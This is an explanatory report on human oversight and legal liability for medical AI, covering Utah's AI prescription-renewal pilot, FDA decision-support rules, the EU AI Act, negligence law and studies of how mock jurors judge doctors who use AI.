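| What the AI did | What physicians concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| | The first wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
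| | Neither found renewal appropriate | 2 |
| Passed the case to a physician (28) | The physician agreed with the AI's caution | 19 |
| | The physician thought it was too cautious | 9 |

The headline agreement of 97% combines the first two rows. This figure favors the AI because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. Nobody rechecked the 66 that the first physician accepted, some of which may have been wrong. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each request on information the AI had gathered. The state has since begun an independent review.

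Agreement in a few hundred cases also can't rule out rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, a group of 250 renewals would contain no such error about 78% of the time. In phase two, 10,000 renewals would include about ten serious errors. Reviewing a 10% sample would catch about one of them, after the patient had received the drug.

Doctronic's earlier evidence doesn't fill the gap. Its proposal cites a study in which the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. But those were urgent-care visits, and the company's founders co-wrote the study. The state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. It says that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but that the office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

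The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the pilot agreement only afterwards, and called for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. This is a fair defence of phase one, but it will no longer apply once the programme moves beyond that phase, as it is intended to do.

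Another question is how much the AI needs to know about the patient. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared this with the information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison matters because a busy doctor may also renew a drug without opening the record. But without the record, the AI could miss that last week's blood test showed failing kidneys, because an interview can't reveal a result the patient doesn't know about.

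The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital (a sedative used for headaches) and flecainide (a heart-rhythm drug). The first term of the agreement ran until October 2026, and the office had to make a new decision to continue it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published on 4 November, says the state kept the programme after the board's protest, but doesn't mention whether the agreement was renewed.

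Utah has gone further with Nolla Health, whose AI began choosing new acne treatments for patients on 5 October. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, for the next 400 in weekly checks afterwards, and then at least 10% in monthly checks. The pilot covers only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Starting a treatment requires more judgement than renewing one, but the worst likely outcome is much milder than with many of the drugs on Doctronic's list.

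### Dividing the work

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue that doctors and AI should often work separately. They start from experiments in which doctors with AI did little better than doctors alone, or worse than the AI alone. If doctors discount good advice and follow bad advice, giving a doctor and an AI the same case wastes the strengths of each.

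One proposal offers three ways to divide radiology work between AI and radiologists. The AI can go first, for instance by collecting the relevant history from the record, before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can interpret the scan first and have the AI draft the report. Or the hospital can divide up whole cases, with the AI handling the clear ones and radiologists handling the rest. Only this third option removes the doctor's decision from some patients' care.

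Dividing scans between an AI and a radiologist produces fewer errors than using the AI alone if the radiologist makes fewer errors on the scans where the AI's confidence is low. In an invented example, an AI reads 1,000 scans and makes 50 errors, 7 of them on the 700 scans where its confidence is high and 43 on the other 300. If a radiologist reads those 300 without AI and makes 30 errors, the total falls to 37.

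Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI's errors on its confident cases rise from 7 to 28. The total rises to 58 even if the radiologist does as well as before, and no one reviews the scans where the extra errors occur. The proposal therefore depends on the AI's confidence remaining a reliable guide to its accuracy as conditions change. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a cautious design for prostate scans that sends uncertain images to radiologists and lets users override the AI, for example when image quality is poor.

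Another reply is that the evidence against having clinicians work with AI is less uniform than the proposal suggests. Working with AI improved results in Nairobi and in the lung pathology trial, and some of the experiments that found no benefit used written cases or old scans. Radiologists might also work better with AI if someone can work out how to teach them to combine its predictions with their own evidence.

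Dividing scans between software and radiologists could also weaken radiologists' skills. Someone who reads only difficult scans gets little practice at recognising what is normal, and a trainee may never learn it. A simple scan can also belong to a patient whose situation is complicated. MASAI partly avoids both problems because its software chose which scans got a second reader, while a radiologist still read every scan. This saved nearly half the reading work, which may be most of what a hospital short of radiologists needs. Going further would save more, but it needs a trial in which no human reads some patients' images.

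### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Many critics of the clinician in the loop object to oversight that exists only on paper. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) calls such oversight "symbolic reassurance", partly because clinicians work under constraints that stop them from questioning outputs properly. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises the work of the law professor W. Nicholson Price II, who thinks current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians to make each recommendation safe.

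Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen propose four conditions for telling real oversight from oversight that exists only on paper. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, their 2026 commentary, lists them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene.

Knowledge means knowing what the system is for and how it tends to fail, which a clinician can learn without following its full calculations. Time depends on staffing. A physician who must approve 40 AI consultations an hour has 90 seconds for each, however well she understands the software. Authority means she can reject an output without permission or penalty, and intervention means her rejection takes effect before the patient is harmed. One condition can't make up for the lack of another, since a doctor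 with enough knowledge, time and authority still can't stop a prescription the patient has already taken.

An agent makes these conditions harder to meet. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that clinicians may need to know what the agent has already done, what it will do next, and when it will stop or ask for help. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds the requirement that staff be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable.

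Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build in the conditions for clinician oversight from when they buy a system until they retire it. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* similarly asks for human control over design, approval and later monitoring, as well as over each patient's care. This is sensible because clinicians at the bedside can't give themselves the time or authority they need.

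The four conditions make oversight possible but don't guarantee that it works. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were free to reject the AI's predictions, yet on average the predictions didn't help them. The conditions come from a commentary, so it remains to be tested whether hospitals that meet them have fewer errors.

The MASAI arrangement meets the conditions fairly comfortably. The radiologist sees the mammogram as well as the AI's score and marks, so she can judge it without relying on the software. She plausibly has enough time because the workload is lower, though a hospital could use the savings to cut staff. Her reading counts towards the decision to recall the woman, and she gives it before the woman gets a result. The least certain condition is knowledge, because reading mammograms well doesn't teach a radiologist which cancers this system tends to miss.

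In phase two of the Utah pilot, the physician named on a prescription would not have the final decision. According to Utah's published answers, every AI renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and she can approve it through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. She might know that protocol very well, but she would spend no time on the individual patient, and the renewal would reach the pharmacist before she saw it, too late for her to refuse it. The pharmacist could still question the renewal, and the 10% sample might reveal a pattern of mistakes. Phase two could turn out to be safe, but its safety would come from the restricted drug list, the rules for passing on difficult cases, the pharmacists and the later checks, not from the named physician, who may never have seen the prescription.

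## What the law requires and who is held responsible

The law relies on clinicians' review of AI in two different ways. In the United States, whether clinicians can review the software's recommendations helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. If a patient is harmed, what the clinician did with the output helps determine who is liable. An injured patient could sue a physician over an AI prescription renewal that carries the physician's name, even if the physician never saw it.

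### Software outside US device law

In December 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance for makers, explains the four criteria for this exclusion. Software that fails any of them can still be a device.

| To stay outside, the software must | Example that fails |
|---|---|
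| Not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor | A program that measures a lung nodule on a CT scan |
| Work with medical information, such as test results or guidelines | A program that works from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Support a health professional's decision or make recommendations to her | An app that calculates insulin doses for the patient |
| Let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it | A tool that doesn't disclose which findings it used |

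Most products on the FDA's list of AI devices remain regulated because of the rule on images and signals. Gitau's plasma cell counter would be a device for the same reason. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and a monitor's stream of readings as a pattern, though it accepts that the two lie on a continuum.

These criteria sort software by its inputs as well as its risks. A program that suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can avoid active regulation, but one that makes the same suggestion from the scan itself can't, even if it is right more often.

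### What independent review requires

The independent-review criterion comes closest to requiring that clinicians understand medical AI. But it concerns what the maker intends, so a tool can meet it even if busy clinicians never review its output.

The FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, users and patients, and identify the data it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and on whom. Each output should include the relevant facts about the patient and note any missing or unexpected data. Makers may use another approach if it also enables independent review.

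None of this requires an interpretable model. A summary of the general method can be enough, however complex the software is. But the FDA also wants the clinician to see how the logic applied to the individual patient. In one of its examples, software uses the medical record and the radiologist's report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, the decision isn't urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to assess the evidence. The FDA still considers the software a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, how independent the test data were, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

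The maker might fix the last fault by adding a feature attribution chart, but this is unlikely to protect patients. The criterion assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will rely on their own judgement, but radiologists in the GPT-4 trial followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, whether or not they were shown step-by-step reasoning. The FDA says makers may need usability testing "in some cases". A better test would include wrong recommendations and count how many of them clinicians reject.

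### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool had to offer a list of options to stay outside regulation, even when only one was clinically sensible. The main change is that the FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when a tool gives a single recommendation in such cases, provided it meets the other criteria. A program may therefore recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider if it is the only sensible choice.

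*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, says that such software can now count as a non-device. Covington, another law firm, explains more carefully that the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the statute and has only promised not to enforce it here. A later administration could therefore withdraw the promise without asking Congress. The FDA's guidance also doesn't define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate".

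The FDA also doesn't plan to enforce its rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains subject to FDA oversight.

The 24-hour example reflects the FDA's concern about urgent decisions. In 2022, the agency treated urgency as a reason to conclude that software did more than make recommendations, and critics replied that the statute doesn't mention urgency. The FDA now bases the restriction mainly on the need for independent review, which a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for. Covington sees little practical difference between the two approaches, and the guidance still doesn't define "time-critical".

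The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review criterion, warning that urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley objects that the agency supports this with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the mammography experiment and the Michigan trial provide much better evidence for the concern. They also suggest that the FDA overestimates how much having more time reduces the bias. The clinicians in Michigan accepted a biased model's predictions while filling in an online survey, with no patient waiting.

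Covington adds that the guidance doesn't explain how products built on generative AI could meet the criteria. A clinician can ask a chatbot almost anything, and its sources may change with each answer, so the maker would struggle to describe in advance the basis of the chatbot's recommendations.

### A sepsis alert and a list of kidney treatments

One of the FDA's examples of a medical device is software that analyses patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts a clinician. It counts as a device because it points to a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision, although it uses no images and a professional decides what to do. By the same reasoning, software like Sepsis Watch would be a device even though a nurse screens the alerts.

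The other program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the patient's record and matches them to a practice guideline. The doctor can see which guideline it used, how the patient met each condition and what data were missing. She has time to repeat the matching herself, so the software falls outside device law.

The kidney program therefore needs no FDA review before sale. If it misreads the units of a blood test and recommends the wrong treatment, the doctor may be the first person able to notice.

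### State laws on insurers and clinicians

Some US states require by law that a human make certain decisions about care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history. Insurers also can't use a tool that bases its result solely on group data.

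This safeguard covers the decisions most likely to deprive patients of care. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the review, so a physician who confirms one proposed denial after another might technically comply. The law also doesn't apply to employers that fund their own health plans, because federal law largely exempts them from state insurance rules. A similar Arizona law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and prohibits the director from relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

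Other states regulate care itself. Texas allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois lets therapists use AI for support but bars it from making therapeutic decisions on its own.

California's AB 3030 requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person. The law doesn't require the label if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A doctor who skims a draft and sends it could therefore leave the patient unaware that AI wrote it.

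### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU has no direct equivalent of the US exclusion. Its device law generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and that requirement makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. The kidney program would probably have to satisfy both laws in Europe.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Start for medical devices |
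|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Maker | Make the system clear enough for users to interpret its output, and supply instructions | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Maker | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Hospital or other user | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers and monitor the system | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Hospital or other user | Explain the AI's role in certain decisions to the people affected | Most devices fall outside it |

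Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it unsafe. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it performs for particular groups of people. If the system can provide information that helps explain its outputs, the maker must include it, but the article doesn't ban opaque models.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. Oversight must suit the system's risk and autonomy. The article does not require a clinician to approve every medical output, so an autonomous eye test could comply if competent people monitor it and can switch it off.

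Article 26 requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, advises hospitals to designate qualified staff for each high-risk system and give them the technical means to adapt or deactivate it. It also recommends "explainability dashboards" as best practice. A hospital may gain less from spending its budget on dashboards than from giving reviewers more time, which the guide doesn't mention.

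The Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed these duties for medical devices by a year. The Commission's new power to narrow makers' duties also covers Articles 13 and 14, so the Commission could reduce what makers must do under those articles while the hospital's duties stay the same.

A revision of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 could have a bigger effect. It would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements through device law. The August 2028 date stands unless the EU's lawmakers adopt the proposal, but makers have to plan for the possibility that these articles, as now written, will never apply to devices.

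Under Article 86, people who believe an AI-assisted decision has harmed their health, safety or rights have a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers only systems in a separate list called Annex III. The high-risk duties for those systems start on 2 December 2027. The list includes emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of health insurance, but not an image reader that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

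### How a human signature can cost a patient an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can also help people get an explanation. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. If an exception allows the automated decision, the person can usually still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 adds a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) points out that this right presupposes records that someone can interpret.

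A doctor's review can weaken a patient's claim to know how a decision was made, because that claim is clearest when the decision is "solely" automated. If software alone refuses a patient priority for surgery, she can demand information about its logic. She loses her clearest claim to that information once a doctor reviews and confirms the refusal, though she might reasonably want both the doctor's judgement and the explanation.

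A hospital can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve automated decisions as a formality. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A medical risk score that doctors almost never override might also qualify, but it is uncertain whether the court's reasoning about lending would apply to hospitals.

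Better human oversight therefore weakens the patient's right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 of the EU AI Act avoids this problem because it covers decisions that people make based on AI output, but it leaves out most medical devices. If a radiologist carefully reviews an AI image reader's wrong answer and accepts it, the patient may have no right to an explanation under either law. She would have to rely on national rules, such as a right to see her medical records.

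### When a clinician follows wrong advice

Berz examines English negligence law using the example of an AI tool that fails to flag a brain tumour. To add some detail, suppose a man with headaches has a brain scan. The tool finds nothing, the doctor orders no more tests, and another hospital discovers the tumour a year later.

A doctor isn't negligent just because an AI tool made a mistake. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor meets the standard of care by following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must withstand logical scrutiny. If the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommended the tool and the doctor used it as intended, relying on it would normally be reasonable.

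The answer could change if the patient also had weakness in one arm, or if the instructions warned that nobody had tested the tool on patients like him. A doctor who ignored either fact might be negligent. The patient would then have to prove that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. If the tumour was already untreatable, he would lose that part of the case.

The patient could sue the maker instead, but he would have to prove that the product was defective. Even a well-tested tool misses some tumours, so one miss is weak evidence of a defect. He could therefore suffer serious harm from a wrong output and receive no compensation.

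Missing records may help a claimant if the defendant had a duty to keep them. In *Keefe*, an industrial deafness case, the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to take required noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court refused to draw a similar conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that courts could apply the same principle to AI. Legal duties to log AI outputs therefore matter in court as well as in safety investigations, because a court may view a claimant's evidence more favourably if the hospital has breached them.

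### When a clinician overrides right advice

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), published in the *BMJ*, describes the other case, in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She thinks a lump is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and document why she isn't ordering a biopsy. Suppose she does this and the lump turns out to be cancer.

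Berz argues that a tool's greater average accuracy shouldn't by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. The tool may be more accurate than the average doctor but not the doctor using it, or it may be less accurate for patients like that doctor's. Berz thinks doctors have a duty to follow a tool's advice only if the tool is lawful and suitable for the case, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. A doctor who departs from such a tool's advice then needs a reason based on evidence, and a general distrust of computers isn't enough.

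She might have a good one, because flags for a rare disease are often wrong, as in the plasma cell example. In Berz's example, where 1% of women have cancer, a woman with a positive mammogram has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, even though the test finds 90% of cancers. If the thyroid tool's flags are right just as rarely, the endocrinologist's judgement was probably sensible even though it proved wrong.

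A 9% chance of cancer still deserves attention. A US judge, Learned Hand, gave a formula that Berz treats as a way of thinking about the problem, since it isn't an English legal test:

$$B < P \times L$$

A person is careless if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of harm, $P$, times the size of the loss, $L$. Suppose a clinician can check an AI's output with a repeat scan that costs £150, and skipping the scan carries a 2% risk of a delayed diagnosis that would cause £60,000 of harm. The expected loss is £1,200, so she should order the scan. She can be negligent for not checking even if she thinks the AI is probably wrong.

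$P$ is difficult to find. If the maker doesn't reveal how often the tool's flags are right for patients like hers, neither the doctor nor the court can do this calculation properly.

### What mock jurors decide

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of US adults to imagine a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that choice.

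Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and added German adults and doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so doctors' opinions matter more there than jurors' do. The average ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received, were:

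| Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, AI agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, AI disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, AI agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, AI disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

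Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, US doctors scored 1.2 points higher when the AI agreed with them, whichever dose they gave. By 2023, the difference was only 0.4 points. The public may have become less impressed by AI, though differences between the samples could also explain the drop. For German doctors, the AI's agreement made a clear difference only when they gave the nonstandard dose, raising their scores by about 0.8 points.

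Both teams conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. That seems right, since participants broadly tolerated doctors who followed nonstandard advice. But Tacconelli and colleagues counted ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points here, which could hide differences that matter in a close case.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that asked more than 1,300 participants about missed diagnoses. In one scenario, a radiologist failed to see bleeding in the brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

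When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient over the radiologist from half to a third. Keeping records of an AI tool's error rates may therefore protect a hospital's staff as well as its patients.

When a radiologist reads a scan also affects how jurors judge a missed diagnosis. In a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI again spotted a bleed that a radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in his duty when he read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand.

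A second reading takes time, and it may do more to protect the radiologist from liability than to protect the patient. In the chest X-ray experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that forming a view before seeing the AI's output improved diagnosis. A hospital that adopts second readings on its lawyers' advice might not reduce the number of bleeds it misses.

Participants individually judged short invented cases. They heard no competing experts and didn't deliberate with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle. The cases also start after the harm has happened, so the experiments don't measure how likely each choice is to cause it. Still, the results suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid blame should agree with the AI. Grayson Baird of Brown, who worked on both radiology experiments, warns that this exposes patients to unnecessary tests and anxiety.

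### The clinician as a liability sink

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Regulators borrowed the idea from engineering, hoping to keep AI safe without slowing its deployment. This approach relies on clinicians, who are already short of time and attention, to care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. When they fail, they are ultimately answerable for a product they didn't design.

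US device law provides the clearest support for this argument. The FDA leaves the kidney program unregulated because a doctor can check it. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about the UK, where describing a product as decision support makes it cheaper and quicker to bring to market.

The argument fits the EU less well. Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend clinician approval before anyone acts on an output. But the EU's AI Act also gives makers extensive duties and doesn't require approval of each output. Their criticism is strongest for software with no regulated maker. They note that hospitals often develop their own emergency risk scores, and that the generative AI used in primary care is often a general-purpose product.

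Lawton and colleagues explain why patients would sue the doctor even if the software caused the mistake. A negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence and a shorter chain of causation than a claim against the software's maker. The doctor's employer is usually liable for her negligence, so the patient can expect someone to pay. To win against the maker, the patient has to find and prove a defect inside an opaque system, which requires expensive experts, so the liability falls on the clinician instead.

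Even if the hospital pays, the court has found the doctor personally at fault. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. They may also learn nothing useful from the mistake, because nobody can tell them why the AI made it, and they could simply decide to switch the AI off.

Lawton and colleagues' comparison with cars shows that a person can have formal control with little real ability to affect the outcome. They report that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot handed back control less than a second before impact. A doctor usually has more time, but may lack information that only the maker has, such as the software's lower accuracy for some ethnic groups.

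These are mostly arguments about how the law is likely to work. Counting how often doctors, hospitals and makers each paid in real settlements would test them much better than another hypothetical case.

### Why clinicians should still answer for decisions

Berz gives the strongest defence of keeping the clinician accountable. Negligence depends on whether someone treated a particular patient reasonably, which average results can't show. A tool could improve results overall while harming people with rare conditions or those its training data barely covered. A doctor who has to give reasons must consider whether the output makes sense for this patient. Without a doctor in that role, design choices and commercial incentives could end up determining care.

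Removing all liability from doctors would also remove one of their reasons to examine cases carefully. In the thyroid case, only the endocrinologist could examine the patient and order another scan, and it would be odd if it made no legal difference whether she did.

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) argues that the idea of physicians bearing final responsibility poorly reflects modern medicine. It describes three levels at which medical AI can be governed: central review by a body such as the FDA, local checks by the hospital, and oversight by the clinician with the patient. Each can catch different faults. An endocrinologist can't discover from one ultrasound that her AI tool fails on a certain scanner, but a hospital that tests the tool on 500 patients might.

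These positions are easier to reconcile if the duty to explain a decision is separate from the duty to pay for an error. The doctor can owe the patient an honest account of what she did and why, while the cost of an error could fall on whoever had the best chance of preventing it. For a faulty update, that is the maker.

### Contracts, product liability and insurance

Hospitals can shift some of the cost through contracts. Under English law, a doctor who has to pay a patient may seek a contribution from the software company, but Lawton and colleagues warn that the company's contract may contain a clause excluding this. A hospital could refuse that clause and require the company to pay if the software performs below its stated sensitivity. Large hospital groups have the bargaining power to do this, but a small clinic will probably have to accept the standard terms.

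Reforming product liability would help patients directly. Lawton and colleagues say the UK's 1987 law appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. Liability also depends on the product's condition when it was supplied, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. Makers can defend themselves by showing that they couldn't have found the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

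The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. These presumptions would help the man with the brain tumour, though a single missed tumour still might not be enough to show that a defect is likely. The EU also planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it.

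Berz cites two other proposals, which would divide the cost by law. One would allocate liability according to each party's technical influence and control. The other would make someone liable for an AI's conduct much as an employer is for an employee's. The first would be fair in principle, but when the maker, the company that adapted the model and the hospital have all changed a system, courts could take years to work out each party's share.

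Insurance avoids much of that argument. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham that clinicians and software companies pay into a shared scheme that covers harm from AI. Berz suggests considering no-fault compensation in limited areas, so that patients there wouldn't have to prove negligence. No-fault compensation suits the brain tumour case, in which everyone may have acted reasonably.

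If a hypothetical tool read 500,000 scans a year and its errors seriously harmed 50 patients, at an average cost of £200,000 each, the fund would need £10 million a year, or £20 a scan. Charging every maker the same £20 would weaken the incentive to improve, so the premium should rise with a product's error rate. An insurer would need reliable figures on how often each product is wrong in ordinary care to set the premium fairly.

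## How to judge the evidence before a system is used

Insurers that set premiums by error rate, hospitals that buy a product and patients affected by it all need to know how often it is wrong in ordinary care. Many makers have tested their products only on stored records, which can't establish that rate. Researchers can gather better evidence in six steps, each usually costing more than the last.

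### From stored records to patients' health

| Step | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open about clinicians using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Run the model on records they kept out of training | Whether the model works on new cases from the same source | Whether clinicians would use it at all |
| External validation | Run it on patients from another place or period | Whether its accuracy holds up elsewhere | Whether anyone would act on its output |
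| Silent trial | Run it in live care but hide the output | Whether it works on data as they arrive, and how many alerts it would send | How staff would respond to those alerts |
| Reader study | Have clinicians judge the same cases with and without AI | Whether AI improves their answers | Whether they would do the same on a busy shift |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets the AI | Whether AI changes the care patients get | Whether the change makes them healthier |
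| Health outcomes | Count deaths, complications or disability in such a trial | Whether patients are better off | Whether other hospitals' staff would get the same result |

A held-out test is only as reliable as its labels. Gitau wants developers to report how far their experts agreed, for instance with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two haematologists each label 5% of cells as plasma cells and agree on 94% of all cells. That is only 3.5 percentage points more than the 90.5% they would reach by labelling cells at random at those rates, because nearly every label would be "not a plasma cell".

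$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 1,000 cells, these two experts would each identify 50 plasma cells but agree on only 20 of them. A model that agreed with either expert on 94% of all cells could be just as unreliable at identifying plasma cells.

In a silent trial, doctors don't see the software's alerts, so the alerts can't influence the care used to judge their accuracy. Once hospitals switch the alerts on, they can prompt doctors to order tests and treatments, and researchers often use those same orders to decide who had the disease. The software can then look accurate partly because doctors followed it.

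Randomised trials have their own difficulties, because the AI goes to the clinician but the result that matters is the patient's. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a trial may find no benefit because the software delivers useful advice in an unhelpful way. They also separate the effect of AI on the first day from its effect after clinicians get used to it:

$$\text{effect in regular use} = \text{effect at first use} + \text{change through habit}$$

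If an alert at first raises the share of correct decisions by six percentage points, but four of those points are lost as staff tire of it, the lasting gain is two points. A one-week trial would measure a gain of close to six. In many trials, each doctor also sees AI advice for some patients but not for others. Wang and Baiocchi's simulations suggest that this design gives biased results when doctors' habits change, because what they learn from the AI affects how they treat the patients whose advice is hidden.

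Only 3 of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of sepsis alerts in emergency care, looked at what happened in real care after the alerts. In one of them, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster antibiotics are a good sign, but they don't prove that fewer patients died.

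*From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a larger analysis of 22 studies in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality in relative terms. This is encouraging, but an association across studies of mixed design can't establish that the alerts caused the difference.

Readers should also check how later articles describe a study. The TREWS researchers didn't assign patients at random, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls their work a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

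### What a positive result means when disease is rare

Researchers often fill reader studies with diseased cases, because a study with 2 cancers in 100 scans would need thousands of scans to measure anything. This makes positive results look more reliable than they will be in ordinary care because, as with the plasma cells, positive predictive value falls with prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

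$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the results at 20% and 2% prevalence are:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\% \qquad \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

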